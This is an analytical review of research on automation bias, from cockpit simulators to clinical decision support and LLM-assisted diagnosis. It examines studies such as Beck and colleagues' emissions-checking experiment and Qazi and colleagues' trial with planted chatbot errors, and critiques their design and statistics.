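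Mosier and colleagues found that imposing accountability on pilots made no significant difference, possibly because professional pilots already feel responsible for the aircraft and an experimenter's instructions add little. However, pilots who said they felt accountable for how they worked with the automation checked it more often and made fewer errors. This link came from an analysis done after the fact, and careful people may be more likely both to feel responsible and to check.

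### Why would anyone follow the wrong instrument?

The simplest explanation for automation bias is that people save effort. Suppose a pilot sees a warning that engine 1 is on fire. To check it, the pilot has to find the right gauges, read them and compare them with the warning. The pilot expects them to agree, based on past experience, and so shuts the engine down without checking. On this account, the pilot never weighs any contrary evidence.

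Skitka tested this by removing the effort of checking the gauges. In a written scenario, 70 students imagined flying a plane whose computer reported a fire in engine 1 while the gauges showed that engine 2 was failing. The students read how reliable each source was, then chose which engine to shut down. The scenario had 18 versions, with different reliabilities and risks. On a scale from −1 (always follow the gauges) to +1 (always follow the computer), the students' average was 0.01. They mostly followed whichever source was more reliable. Skitka concluded that commission errors in the simulator came from failing to look at the gauges rather than from discounting what they showed.

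That conclusion fits poorly with the usual definition of automation bias, in which people discount contradictory information. It is also limited because the students had no other tasks and the scenario spelled out the contradiction for them. Outside the laboratory, a person can look at the right information without taking it in. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* describes studies in which participants opened enough information to see that the software was wrong, but followed it anyway.

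In two further scenarios, about a car and a nuclear power plant, the students again had no general preference for the computer. But in the nuclear scenario they tended to follow whichever source recommended shutting the reactor down, averaging 0.36 when this was the computer and −0.38 when it was the gauges. In the simulator, the aid always recommended action, while the gauges usually implied doing nothing. Some of the commission errors there may therefore reflect a preference for action, whichever source recommends it.

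Another proposed mechanism is that people treat the machine as an authority. They assume it has better information or judgment, so when it conflicts with a gauge, they doubt the gauge or themselves. Students who believed that the aid made them more accurate did make more commission errors (a correlation of 0.59). But as a group, the students underestimated the aid, thinking that about 82% of its instructions were right when 94% were. Exaggerated faith in the machine therefore cannot explain most of what they did.

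People may also hand over responsibility to the aid, as they sometimes do with human colleagues. Psychologists call this social loafing. In one experiment, people working in threes made more than twice as many errors at spotting brief flashes on a screen as people working alone. Similarly, a person who thinks of the aid as a crew member whose job is to watch the gauges may stop watching them and turn to something else. The highest correlation Skitka found, 0.66, was between commission errors and feeling that the aid had taken over responsibility. However, the students answered these questions after the task, so some may have been explaining their behaviour to themselves. If the aid freed their attention, they didn't obviously use it, since their tracking was no better than the unaided group's and they found the work just as hard.

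These mechanisms call for different remedies. Alberdi (2009) therefore objects to the word "over-reliance", arguing that it misleads people about the causes and so about the remedy. Training is a popular response that does not address every cause. Teaching operators about the machine's weaknesses might help those who trust it too much, but might do little for those who are looking elsewhere when it fails.

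### Complacency and bias as one problem of attention

In their 2010 review, Parasuraman and Manzey tried to bring these findings together. They argued that complacency (a lapse in monitoring) and automation bias overlap, and that both depend on how people divide their attention. In their account, when an aid works well for a while, its user checks the underlying data less often and spends the time on other tasks. As long as nothing goes wrong, checking less seems justified, so the user checks even less. If the aid then fails to report a fault, the user misses it. If it gives a wrong instruction, the user follows it, either without looking at the contrary evidence or without properly taking it in. Noticing a failure can interrupt this process by making the user more watchful.

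On this theory, experts should be vulnerable too, because knowing how to read a gauge doesn't help someone who isn't looking at it. Simple practice should not fix the problem either, since each uneventful session gives the user another reason not to check. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that automation bias affects novices and experts, individuals and teams, and that training and instructions cannot prevent it.

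The evidence on training is a little more hopeful. Skitka gave the cockpit task to 144 students, working alone or in pairs. Students who learned about omission and commission errors beforehand followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong instructions (43%), compared with 3.84 (64%) for those with ordinary training. The extra training had no effect on omission errors. Neither telling students that they *must* verify the aid's instructions, nor adding the word "Verify" to each instruction, nor giving them a partner made a significant difference. A later study by Mosier's group, cited by Parasuraman and Manzey, suggested that training had no effect.

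The findings on expertise are easier to understand if we separate experience with the task from experience with the machine. Goddard found that doctors who knew more about the medical problem tended to rely less on software and to spot its mistakes more often, though experience did not fully protect them. An expert often already has an answer in mind, and so notices when the software gives a different one. By contrast, one experiment found that people monitored a system less well as they became familiar with it, as Parasuraman and Manzey's theory would predict. A doctor who has spent ten years diagnosing heart disease and six months using a reliable program has both kinds of experience, and they may have opposite effects on how carefully the doctor checks the program's advice.

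The theory also fits the finding that people catch fewer errors when a system is usually reliable. A more accurate system can still be safer, even if its users miss a larger share of its mistakes. Suppose one system is wrong in 10% of cases and its users miss 40% of the mistakes, while another is wrong in 1% and its users miss 80%. Users of the first let through 4 errors per 100 cases, and users of the second let through 0.8.

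### What the clinical reviews found

Hospitals began to adopt software that interprets test results, suggests diagnoses and warns about drugs, and researchers found similar problems there. Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2011), in *Automation bias*, searched the literature across several fields and included 74 of the 13,821 papers they found. Most of the research showed that decision support improved performance overall. In the thesis with the fuller account, Goddard says few studies had set out to examine the effect of wrong advice. Most reported it in passing, and they rarely gave the software's accuracy.

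Only four studies were similar enough to combine. In three, participants interpreted electrocardiograms (ECGs), recordings of the heart's electrical activity. In the other, nurses looked for errors in drug infusions. The percentages below are the shares of cases in which participants made the error in question.

| Task and year of study | With wrong computer output | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
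| ECGs, 1995 | 55 of 63 (87%) | 40 of 57 (70%) |
| ECGs, 2003 | 93 of 180 (52%) | 78 of 180 (43%) |
| Drug infusions, 2006 | 38 of 72 (53%) | 29 of 72 (40%) |
| ECGs, 2009 | 45 of 112 (40%) | 25 of 98 (26%) |
| **Total** | **231 of 427 (54%)** | **172 of 407 (42%)** |

Wrong advice made the error about 26% more likely (pooled risk ratio 1.26, 95% confidence interval 1.11 to 1.44). Clinicians made the error in 54% of cases with the wrong advice and in 42% without it. On these figures, nearly four-fifths of the errors made with wrong advice would probably have happened anyway.

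The estimate is less certain than its confidence interval suggests. In the 2003 study, 30 physicians produced all 360 readings, but the analysis appears to treat those readings as independent. The infusion study compared computer-generated orders with handwritten ones, which isn't quite the same as comparing wrong advice with no advice. With only four studies, Goddard could not properly test whether researchers had left null results unpublished.

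Four other studies recorded people's answers before and after they consulted the software. Answers changed from right to wrong in 6%, 7%, 8% and 11% of cases. In the study with the 6% rate, answers changed from wrong to right in 12% of cases. Goddard could not pool these rates because the studies had no control group for this outcome.

Goddard then ran a similar experiment with 26 general practitioners (GPs) in Britain's National Health Service. Each wrote prescriptions for 20 invented patients, before and after seeing advice that was right 70% of the time. Their accuracy rose from 50.4% to 58.3%. They corrected a mistake in 13.1% of cases and abandoned a correct answer in 5.2%.

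Like the pathologists' 7%, the 5.2% is a share of all cases. Only 156 of the 520 cases came with wrong advice, and if the GPs' correct first answers were spread evenly, they started out right in about 79 of those. Wrong advice reversed 27 correct answers (5.2% of 520), or roughly a third of those 79. By the same reasoning, right advice corrected a wrong answer in about 38% of the cases where it could. The GPs were almost as likely to switch to bad advice as to good. On this measure, their main difficulty was telling good advice from bad, but they were also too reluctant to change their minds, since they would have scored 70% by accepting all the advice.

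Lyell and Coiera (2017), in *Automation bias and verification complexity*, found automation bias in people doing a single task, typically a diagnosis that was difficult to verify. Researchers who studied cockpits and control rooms had come to think that the bias occurs only when people are doing several things at once. Lyell and Coiera identified 890 papers and included 40, with only six of those from health care. They required that participants could have done the task by hand and had some way to verify the automation, and they rated how complex that verification was. A pilot can check an alarm by glancing at a gauge, but a doctor who wants to check a suggested diagnosis may have to work through the whole case again.

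Lyell and Coiera suggested that cognitive load, the amount of mental work a decision demands, causes the bias. But few of the 40 studies reported whether the bias was statistically significant against a control condition. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* tested the load explanation directly. Incorrect software support increased omission errors, and participants made commission errors in more than half of the cases where they could, but neither complex prescriptions nor interruptions changed the rate of automation bias. The difficulty of checking may still matter, since a longer prescription is not necessarily harder to look up.

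### From alarms to chatbots

These earlier machines were very different from LLMs. The aid in the cockpit experiment did only one job, and its users could check it against perfectly accurate gauges. Chatbot users often have no comparable way to check an answer. Someone who asks a chatbot whether a contract allows them to cancel can check the answer only by reading the contract, which is the work they hoped to avoid.

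If Lyell and Coiera are right about verification, chatbots should produce more automation bias than alarms do. Parasuraman and Manzey's theory implies the same, because it holds that people become watchful again when they notice failures, and users who can't easily check an answer will notice fewer of them. One of the older studies, on automated target detection, found no automation bias. The computer's false alarms looked unlike the mistakes people make, so participants could easily dismiss them. A chatbot's errors may be harder to dismiss because they often look like something a competent person would write.

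There is also reason to expect the opposite, because a chatbot's explanation can contain a step that the reader recognises as false, whereas a fire warning gives no reasoning to check. The cockpit research on unannounced events also applies less directly to chatbots, since most people consult a chatbot when they have a question and don't rely on it to monitor for problems. The closest equivalent to an unannounced event is probably a summary that omits a crucial clause.

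There is little direct evidence on whether generative models produce the same bias. *Augmentation or erosion?* says their assured language could plausibly make automation bias more likely, but none of the studies it identified tested this. Recent work with other kinds of AI suggests some similarity to the older findings. In the 2026 experiment by Rosbach and colleagues, pathologists made negative consultations (changing a correct answer to a wrong one after advice) in about 7% of cases, within the 6% to 11% range from the older clinical software. The match may be partly coincidence. The pathologists were also using a specialised image model, which gave them a number and no argument for it.

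## What did the Report's main example, an experiment with 2,784 people, find?

In the Report's main example, Beck and colleagues recruited workers on Prolific, a website for short paid tasks. Each worker saw figures that "the AI" had supposedly taken from company reports and had to say whether the figures were correct. This is a common arrangement, in which an AI does a first pass through thousands of documents and people check its work.

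### The task and the design

Companies publish their greenhouse gas emissions in tables, by year and by "scope". Scope 1 covers a company's own operations, Scope 2 the electricity it buys, and Scope 3 other emissions along its value chain. Each worker saw ten of these tables, one at a time. For example, a line above one table gave the 2020 Scope 3 emissions as 533, "according to the AI". The worker looked for the figure in the table and chose "correct" or "incorrect". The rules for which figures counted as correct were at the bottom of every screen.

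Beck and colleagues wrote the suggestions themselves instead of using an AI, and modelled the wrong ones on mistakes that LLMs had made with similar tables. Researchers call this a Wizard of Oz design. This design gave them full control over which suggestions were wrong and how. Experts had already established the right answers.

They varied three things, with two versions of each, and randomly assigned workers to the eight resulting groups.

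| What varied | The two versions | Effect on the last seven tables |
|---|---|---|
| Effort of correcting | Flag a wrong figure, or flag it and type in the right one | Fewer flags on both wrong and right suggestions |
| First three suggestions | All right, or all wrong | No clear effect |
| Bonus | None, or £0.75 for the most accurate 10% | No clear effect |

Beck and colleagues scored only the last seven tables, since the first three were part of the experiment. Four of the seven suggestions were wrong, so someone who flagged all seven without looking would score 57%. The workers averaged about 67%, only about ten points higher.

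### Which errors did people miss?

The workers caught 82% of the misspelt figures, such as those with two digits confused. They caught about 77% of the figures that came from the wrong cell of the table and belonged to another year or scope. They caught only 31% of the figures that were wrong under the rules at the bottom of the screen.

Beck and colleagues show the overall share of wrong suggestions that people accepted only as bars in a chart, but we can estimate it roughly from these detection rates. If each of the four wrong suggestions contained a different kind of error, people accepted about a third of them, and more than half of those they accepted contained the rule-based error. Many of the people who missed that error may not have understood the rules, in which case they would probably have got that table wrong without any suggestion.

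The misspelt and misplaced figures are better evidence of automation bias, because the right number was on the same screen. Around one worker in five still accepted the wrong one. Some may have looked at the table and deferred to the AI, while others may never have looked. On average, workers spent about as long on screens with wrong suggestions (54 seconds) as on those with right ones (55 seconds), so there is no sign that the errors slowed them down.

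Workers also made the opposite mistake of flagging right suggestions, and by the same rough arithmetic, one table accounts for about four-fifths of these cases. Its suggestion for BlackBerry's emissions was right, but only 21% of workers accepted it. To see that it was right, they had to know that companies can calculate Scope 2 emissions either from the average for the local grid or from the electricity contracts they have signed. Beck and colleagues acknowledge that a different report might have been more informative.

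### The effort of correcting

As Bengio and colleagues write in the Report, workers who had to type in the right figure when they flagged an error accepted more wrong suggestions than workers who only had to flag errors. But those who had to type in the figure also flagged fewer correct suggestions, which the Report's summary leaves out. They were slightly more accurate overall, at 68% against 66%, and this difference was statistically significant in a simple comparison (p = 0.028).

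The benefit disappeared when Beck and colleagues ran a regression that adjusted for demographics, attitudes to AI and time spent on the task. The adjustment for time may be part of the reason. In *Improving Annotation Quality*, a doctoral thesis that includes an earlier version of the study, Beck (2025) mentions that workers took longer when they had to type corrections. If the extra time made them more accurate, adjusting for time would hide some of the benefit.

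The thesis also has the full regression results. Averaged over the other conditions, and applied to a typical error rate of about a third, they imply roughly these figures:

| | Flag only | Flag and type in the right figure |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong suggestions accepted | 31% | 35% |
| Right suggestions flagged | 37% | 30% |

The evidence is stronger for the fall in needless flags than for the rise in missed errors. Among workers who had no bonus and saw three right suggestions first, the fall was clearly statistically significant, but the rise was too small to distinguish from chance.

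The requirement made workers more reluctant to flag anything (a higher criterion, in signal detection terms) but no worse at telling right figures from wrong ones. If the AI were wrong in 10 of every 100 figures, then at the rates above, workers would miss about half an error more per 100 figures and raise about six fewer needless flags. An organisation might welcome that trade-off, unless a missed error had very serious consequences. However, so many of the needless flags came from the BlackBerry table that the reduction might not carry over to other material.

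Survey researchers have long known about this kind of reluctance. If an interviewer asks whether you bought any clothes last month, and each "yes" brings five more questions about price and brand, you may start to answer "no" after a few rounds. Beck and colleagues cite research on this behaviour as the basis for their prediction and describe their result as a replication of that research. But people in such surveys avoid the answer that makes more work for them even though no machine is giving them advice.

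The effect may be larger in real jobs, because the task was only ten tables long and Beck and colleagues suggest that typing corrections could feel more burdensome as a session goes on. Where this is a problem, they recommend having one group judge the suggestions and another correct the flagged ones.

### Attitudes towards AI

The Report also says that people with more favourable attitudes towards AI were less likely to correct its mistakes. This is accurate too, but it comes from fewer than half of the 2,784 participants. Beck and colleagues surveyed 3,187 people about AI and automation and invited them to the main task a week later, but only 1,230 came back. To reach their target, the researchers recruited another 1,554 workers, whose attitudes they never measured.

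In the thesis version, people at or above the middle of the attitude scale had about 38% higher odds of accepting a wrong suggestion than people below it. For a typical worker, that means missing roughly 39% of the errors instead of 32%. The more favourable group also flagged correct suggestions about three percentage points less often, but their overall accuracy was still lower.

Asking about attitudes a week earlier was a good choice because the workers' performance could not have influenced their answers, as it may have in Skitka's cockpit experiments, where students answered questions about the aid after using it. But researchers cannot randomly assign a person's opinion of AI. People who are sceptical of AI may also be more careful in general, or know more about how it fails, and either could explain the difference. The result is a correlation, and does not show that making people more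 sceptical would make them better reviewers.

The sceptics' advantage also depends partly on the AI's unusually high error rate. If the AI were wrong in only 10 cases out of 100, the same differences would mean that sceptics caught less than one extra error per 100 cases and raised two or three extra false alarms, which would make them slightly less accurate overall.

In the thesis's regression, the gap in missed errors between Black and Asian American workers was more than twice as large as the gap between people with different attitudes toward AI, and the gap between the fastest quarter of workers and everyone else was nearly twice as large. These results don't support Beck and colleagues' claim that attitudes were the strongest predictor of performance, ahead of demographic factors. The later paper divides attitudes into four groups instead of two, which could make the differences at the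 extremes look bigger. Still, time spent on the task seems to matter at least as much as attitudes toward AI.

### First impressions and the bonus

The first three suggestions don't seem to have affected how workers treated the rest, although Beck and colleagues expected them to. They thought three wrong figures in a row might make someone distrust the AI, and three right ones might make someone relax. Workers who saw three wrong figures first treated the next seven suggestions much like everyone else, and the result held after the researchers excluded people who had given the same answer on all ten screens.

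This null result is fairly informative because the sample was large. For workers with no bonus and no typing requirement, the thesis estimates suggest that the effect of three bad suggestions on the share of errors missed was between a decrease of 5 percentage points and an increase of 3. A small effect is therefore possible, but a large one is unlikely.

In the same passage of the Report as their main example, Bengio and colleagues write that "early system interactions strongly shape later behaviour", but they don't mention that the example found no such effect. They cite four works for that sentence: the Microsoft review of overreliance and three studies from 2019 to 2021. The sentence also makes a claim about the benefits of slow, deliberate thinking, and the citations do not show which work supports which claim.

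Beck and colleagues cite a contrary result from a 2021 experiment by Nourani and colleagues, in which people who saw a system's strengths before its weaknesses relied on it more and made more errors. The two results may be compatible. Workers in the emissions task got no feedback on their first three answers, so those who missed the AI's early errors had no reason to form a bad impression of it. They could also check each figure against the table in front of them, which made the AI's reputation less important. Beck and colleagues suggest that the workers may have arrived with firm beliefs about AI that three examples couldn't change, or may have judged each suggestion separately.

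Participants may also have formed an impression that quickly faded. The last seven tables came in random order, but the software did not record that order, so the researchers could not check whether participants treated the fourth suggestion differently from the tenth.

The bonus made no clear difference either. It was worth £0.75 on top of a payment of £1.95, and only one worker in ten could win it, so many workers may have ignored it. Beck and colleagues also suggest that people were already trying their best and that the difficulty of the tables held them back. The very low scores on the rule-based error and the BlackBerry table fit that explanation, since a bonus can't give workers knowledge they lack.

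The thesis contains one exception: workers who were offered a bonus and also had to type corrections flagged fewer suggestions than expected from the separate effects of the two conditions. Beck found this difficult to interpret, and in the later paper the researchers write that including such combinations in the analysis made no meaningful difference to their main results. With three manipulations and four measures of performance, we should expect an occasional stray result.

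### Does the experiment show automation bias?

The experiment found that people who reviewed suggestions from a supposed AI let many errors through. It can't show how many of those errors the AI caused, because it had no comparison group that did the task without suggestions. Beck and colleagues list the lack of such a group among the experiment's limitations.

No group saw the same suggestions with a human name attached either, so the experiment can't show that people defer to machines in particular. The theory behind it gives some reason to doubt that they do. Beck and colleagues took the theory from research on "dependent verification", in which one person checks a code that someone else has already given to a survey answer. Those checkers also tend to leave mistakes uncorrected, for reasons that don't require a computer: they save effort, rely on shortcuts, let their feelings about the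 source affect their judgment, and assume there is some logic behind the answer they have been shown.

In the thesis, Beck and colleagues called the tendency to leave errors uncorrected "confirmation bias", which usually means favouring information that fits what one already believes. In the September 2025 paper, they presented the same experiment as a study of automation bias and overreliance. The two descriptions fit the experiment's design equally well.

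The participants also limit how far the findings apply. They were paid online workers with no stake in the emissions figures, and most had no specialist knowledge. Beck and colleagues say experts, students or volunteers might behave quite differently, and ask whether radiologists or loan officers would show the same patterns.

Beck and colleagues' experiment, previously available only as a preprint, was published in the *Harvard Data Science Review* in April 2026, two months after the Report came out. According to the new abstract, only a subset of participants answered the questions about attitudes, and neither the bonus nor the AI's early accuracy meaningfully affected performance. Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment yet. The most useful repeat would add one group that reads the figures from the tables unaided and another that checks the same suggestions attributed to a human.

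## Do doctors follow AI diagnoses that are wrong?

The Report cites four publications as evidence of automation bias in AI-assisted decisions such as medical diagnosis. Three are experiments in which clinicians saw wrong advice. The fourth, *The Burden of Reviewing LLM-Generated Content* (2025) by Joshua Ohde, Lauren Rost and Joshua Overgaard, is an opinion piece. Wade Swenson, founder of the Rural Cancer Institute, calls it a "perspective" in a post in OncoDaily's *Rural Cancer Care*, and says it argues that a human reviewer is not a sufficient safeguard, because reviewing an LLM's text is mentally taxing and changes who is accountable for mistakes. That may be true, but an opinion piece can't show how often reviewers miss errors.

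### Mammograms, brain scans and wounds

Two of the three experiments are now mostly of historical interest, because they tested advice from specialised image-reading systems, not chatbots. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), by Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, was submitted in September 2022, two months before ChatGPT came out. In the experiment, 27 radiologists each read 50 mammograms and rated them on BI-RADS, a standard scale that separates benign findings from likely cancers. Each mammogram came with a category supposedly suggested by an AI system, although the system was simulated. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

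| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

All three groups departed from right suggestions about a fifth of the time, so experienced readers were no more inclined to overrule the AI in general, but they were more likely to overrule it when it was wrong. If every wrong rating in the last column matched the AI's suggestion, inexperienced readers rejected right and wrong suggestions equally often, so their sensitivity (*d′*) was about zero, compared with about 0.8 for very experienced readers. Some readers probably chose a third category that was also wrong, so the true values may be somewhat higher.

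The drop from 80% to 20% is striking, but the experiment had no baseline without AI. The researchers acknowledged this limitation, according to Diagnostic Imaging. *Augmentation or erosion?* also cautions against applying the figures directly to practice, since the AI was simulated.

Some later experiments add the missing baseline by also testing readers without AI. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in blood vessels) in 20 brain scans, with and without AI. In some scans the AI had marked something harmless, such as a normal variation in an artery. Inexperienced readers rated these scans as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but in only 7 of 30 when they saw the AI's false marks. Moderately experienced readers went from 18 to 14, and very experienced readers stayed at 19.

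This experiment compares readers with their own unaided work, so the fall from 63% to 23% is much better evidence that wrong advice does harm. It is still small, with 30 readings per group in each condition. Readers who moved off the lowest rating also might have become only slightly more suspicious, without diagnosing an aneurysm, and a false mark can reasonably prompt a second look.

False reassurance may be more dangerous. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes an experiment in which the median share of cancers that readers found fell from 71% to 39% when the AI had missed the cancer. The readers also looked at the cancers less often and for less time. This fits Parasuraman and Manzey's account, in which people who rely on an aid stop attending to the underlying evidence.

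*Automation Bias in AI-Decision Support* (Kücking, Hübner and colleagues, 2024) studied 133 nurses and 77 physicians in Germany. The participants judged from photographs whether the skin at the edge of a chronic wound had become macerated (softened by moisture). Each participant judged six images alone and then six with an AI recommendation. Half of the recommendations were wrong. The researchers told participants about the recommendations but not that any might be wrong.

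Participants agreed with about 39% of the wrong recommendations, counting "not sure" as half an agreement. The rate was 29% among those with a certificate in wound care and 46% among those without. It was 37.5% for physicians and 39.4% for nurses, but the gap widened to about nine percentage points in a regression that adjusted for training, diagnostic skill and other factors.

These rates are hard to interpret by themselves because the question was essentially yes or no. Someone who ignored the AI and guessed at random would agree with half of its wrong recommendations. The 46% for people without a certificate could therefore mean that they deferred to the AI, or that they couldn't recognise maceration and were guessing.

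A later paper from the same group helps to separate these explanations. *Impact of AI recommendation correctness on diagnostic accuracy in clinical decision-making* (Kücking, Busch and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1,338 decisions by 223 physicians and nurses in a very similar experiment, possibly with some of the same participants. The odds of a correct decision were ten times higher when the AI's recommendation was right than when it was wrong. There would be no such difference if the participants had been guessing without regard to the AI.

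The abstract describes this as being "ten times more likely" to decide correctly, but the tenfold difference is in the odds, not the probability. If people are right 60% of the time with wrong advice, their odds of being right are 1.5 to 1. Multiplying those odds by ten gives 15 to 1, or a 94% probability. They would be about one and a half times as likely to be right, which is still a large effect.

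It was unclear whether the AI helped overall, compared with the unaided first round. That would be expected if about half the advice was wrong, as in the earlier experiment, because losses from bad recommendations could offset gains from good ones. Neither profession nor trust in AI had a significant effect in the later analysis, whereas in the 2024 paper physicians did better than nurses, and people who thought the system more useful accepted more wrong advice. Skill at the task and relevant qualifications helped in both studies. The evidence that skilled clinicians resist wrong advice better is therefore stronger than the evidence about the effect of their attitudes towards AI.

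### A chatbot with planted errors

The third experiment is the Report's only medical citation that tested how doctors respond to wrong diagnoses from an LLM. Qazi and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, recruited 44 physicians from several medical institutions in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training on what LLMs can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. The preprint came out in August 2025, and *NEJM AI* later published the trial.

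Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six vignettes (written cases about invented patients). They could use conventional medical resources and, if they chose, recommendations from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model since surpassed by newer ones. About 70% of the physicians in each group looked at the AI's advice, according to NEJM Clinician.

The researchers randomly assigned 22 physicians to receive unmodified GPT-4o recommendations and 22 to receive recommendations with deliberate, clinically significant errors in three of the six cases. According to the trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?* (2025), the physicians had to name three possible diagnoses for each case, list the findings for and against each, choose the most likely diagnosis and propose up to three next steps. Three doctors who didn't know which group a physician belonged to scored the answers.

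| | Unmodified advice | Errors in three of six cases | Raw gap | Adjusted gap (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 11.6 points | 14.0 points (8.3 to 19.7) |
| Most likely diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | 14.4 points | 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6) |

The main result is usually given as 14 points, although the raw difference between the group averages is 11.6. The larger figure comes from a statistical model that adjusts for differences between the groups other than the advice. With only 22 people in a group, chance can easily put stronger physicians on one side. Based on the factors in the model, the group with flawed advice should have scored about 2.4 points higher than the other group if both had received the same advice. It scored 11.6 points lower instead, so the estimated effect of the errors is 14 points.

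Both figures average over all six cases, including the three in which neither group saw planted errors. If the errors affected only the cases that contained them, the loss in those cases was about twice as large, at 23 points before adjustment and 28 after. On the same assumption, physicians chose the right diagnosis in roughly 62% of the flawed cases, compared with 90% when the advice was unmodified. These are rough estimates, because physicians who spotted one mistake may also have trusted the AI's good advice less.

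That 62% includes physicians who never opened the AI's advice. If their results didn't suffer, the results of those who did open it must have suffered more than the averages suggest. But comparing the two groups isn't a fair test of the advice's effect, because physicians chose whether to consult the AI, and those who felt surest of a diagnosis may have been the least likely to do so.

The interval of 8.3 to 19.7 points is well above zero. It is narrow for a trial with 44 participants because each contributed up to six cases. Answers from the same doctor tend to be similar, so the interval is reliable only if the statistical model accounted for that. The registered plan was to recruit 25 physicians per group and detect a difference of at least 8 points.

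Qazi and colleagues conclude that even AI-trained physicians are vulnerable. Their trial supports this in that 20 hours of training did not stop the AI's errors from making diagnoses worse. But the trial had no untrained group, so it doesn't show that the training was useless. Without the course, the physicians might have lost 14 points or 30. The same researchers have since tested a behavioural nudge as a further safeguard in a trial with 72 physicians.

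### Would a colleague's mistake have done the same?

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object that the result resembles the known effect of wrong information from any source. Doctors routinely receive other people's diagnoses. If a family doctor sends a patient to hospital with a note that reads "probable pneumonia", the hospital doctor may look for signs of pneumonia and think less about a clot in the lung. This isn't automation bias, because the mistake came from a person.

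The trial's control group doesn't resolve this objection, because both groups received advice from the same AI. The only planned difference between them was whether three of the recommendations contained errors. The comparison therefore shows the effect of the errors, but not whether it mattered that they came from a machine.

To test whether physicians defer more to AI than to a colleague, the researchers would have needed a third group that read the same flawed recommendations under the name of a human colleague. The results would suggest more deference to AI only if this group scored higher than the physicians who were told the recommendations came from AI.

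The control group has a second weakness. Its members had good advice, which may have raised their scores. If physicians with no AI would have scored 80% on these cases, then good advice raised scores by about 5 points and the flawed set lowered them by about 7. If they would have scored 73%, the flawed set did no harm on balance, and the whole gap came from good advice helping the control group. According to the registration, larger score differences indicate stronger automation bias, but on this second assumption the gap would be just as wide even though the bias might be slight.

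How much the objection matters depends on what we want to know. A hospital deciding whether to buy a diagnostic chatbot should care that its doctors will adopt some of the chatbot's errors, whether or not they would adopt a colleague's. It should also care how they would do without a chatbot. But the Report cites the trial as evidence of automation bias, and the trial is an incomplete test of whether doctors defer more to automation than to other sources. The missing group would also help in choosing a remedy. If doctors are swayed by any plausible diagnosis they read first, they may need to see things in a different order more than they need lessons on the weaknesses of LLMs.

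The trial does meet one demanding condition, because each vignette contained the patient's findings and so gave the physicians evidence against the planted errors. The scores can't show whether the physicians weighed that evidence and dismissed it, or read the recommendation and skimmed the case.

### Pathologists and medical students

Planted errors give researchers control, but they may be easier or harder to notice than the mistakes a system makes on its own. In the tumour-cell experiment described earlier, Rosbach and colleagues used a working AI model that made its own errors. They had trained it on one collection of breast cancer images and then applied it to images from other collections as well. It was highly accurate on about half of the 20 images and made substantial errors on the rest.

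The experts did better with this imperfect help. Without a time limit, they missed the true percentage by an average of 13.6 points alone and 11.7 with the AI. With a ten-second countdown, the average error was 15.3 points alone and 12.2 with the AI. Some of the improvement could come from practice, since the round with AI always came second, although the rounds were two weeks apart.

The AI brought the experts' estimates closer to the truth on average, but the changes that mattered most for the next test were slightly more often bad than good. Experts crossed the 25% threshold for DNA sequencing to join the AI 67 times, and 38 of those moves were from right to wrong. This can happen because an estimate can improve a lot without crossing the threshold, as when an expert moves from 60% to 45% and the truth is 40%. An expert who moves from 24% to 27% when the truth is 23% has barely moved but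 is now on the wrong side.

Rosbach and colleagues write that the pathologists seemed reluctant to accept predictions that contradicted their first assessment, whether the prediction was right or wrong, and they don't treat deference as the main problem. They also report that time pressure made automation bias more severe but not more frequent. There were 19 negative consultations in each condition, but the average error in them was 27.8 points with the countdown and 19.4 without. With so few cases and such widely varying errors, that difference could easily be due to chance. There is better evidence that the pathologists relied on the AI more under time pressure. Their average reliance, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.48 to 0.54, a statistically significant increase.

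Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues (2024) had already described the 2026 paper's experiment, including the 7% rate, in a paper posted in November 2024, well before the Report's cut-off in December 2025. The 2026 paper added the analysis of anchoring and of individual differences.

In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (July 2026), Hayden, Blanco and colleagues gave 185 second-year medical students a lecture on what AI can and can't do, followed by a diagnostic case with a built-in chatbot. The students ranked the possible diagnoses, consulted the chatbot, and ranked them again. Accuracy improved for 65 students (35%), worsened for 26 (14%), and didn't change for the other 94.

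On balance, the chatbot appears to have helped. The students who did worst at first gained the most, but they also had the most room to improve, and some would probably have done better on a second attempt anyway. Hayden and colleagues report no group that reconsidered the case without AI, which would have shown how many students change their minds just by thinking again.

They interpret the results as consistent with automation bias, because students whose answers got worse and students whose answers improved both rated the AI as more influential than did students whose accuracy didn't change. The students noticed that the chatbot had swayed them, but apparently not whether it had swayed them in the right direction. This is suggestive but almost bound to happen, since a student who realised that a suggestion was bad would not have adopted it. The abstract also doesn't establish that the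 26 students were following wrong advice, because a student can misread a good answer.

### Why the rates differ so much

Read side by side, these experiments seem to disagree about whether wrong advice misleads clinicians occasionally or most of the time.

| Experiment | What the figure counts | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues | Wrong ratings, as a share of mammograms with wrong suggestions | 55% to 80%, depending on experience |
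| Kücking and colleagues (2024) | Wrong recommendations accepted, as a share of all wrong recommendations | 39% |
| Qazi and colleagues | Loss in score, averaged over cases with and without planted errors | 14 points |
| Hayden and colleagues | Students whose accuracy fell, as a share of all students | 14% |
| Rosbach and colleagues | Correct first answers reversed to match wrong advice, as a share of all aided assessments | 7% |

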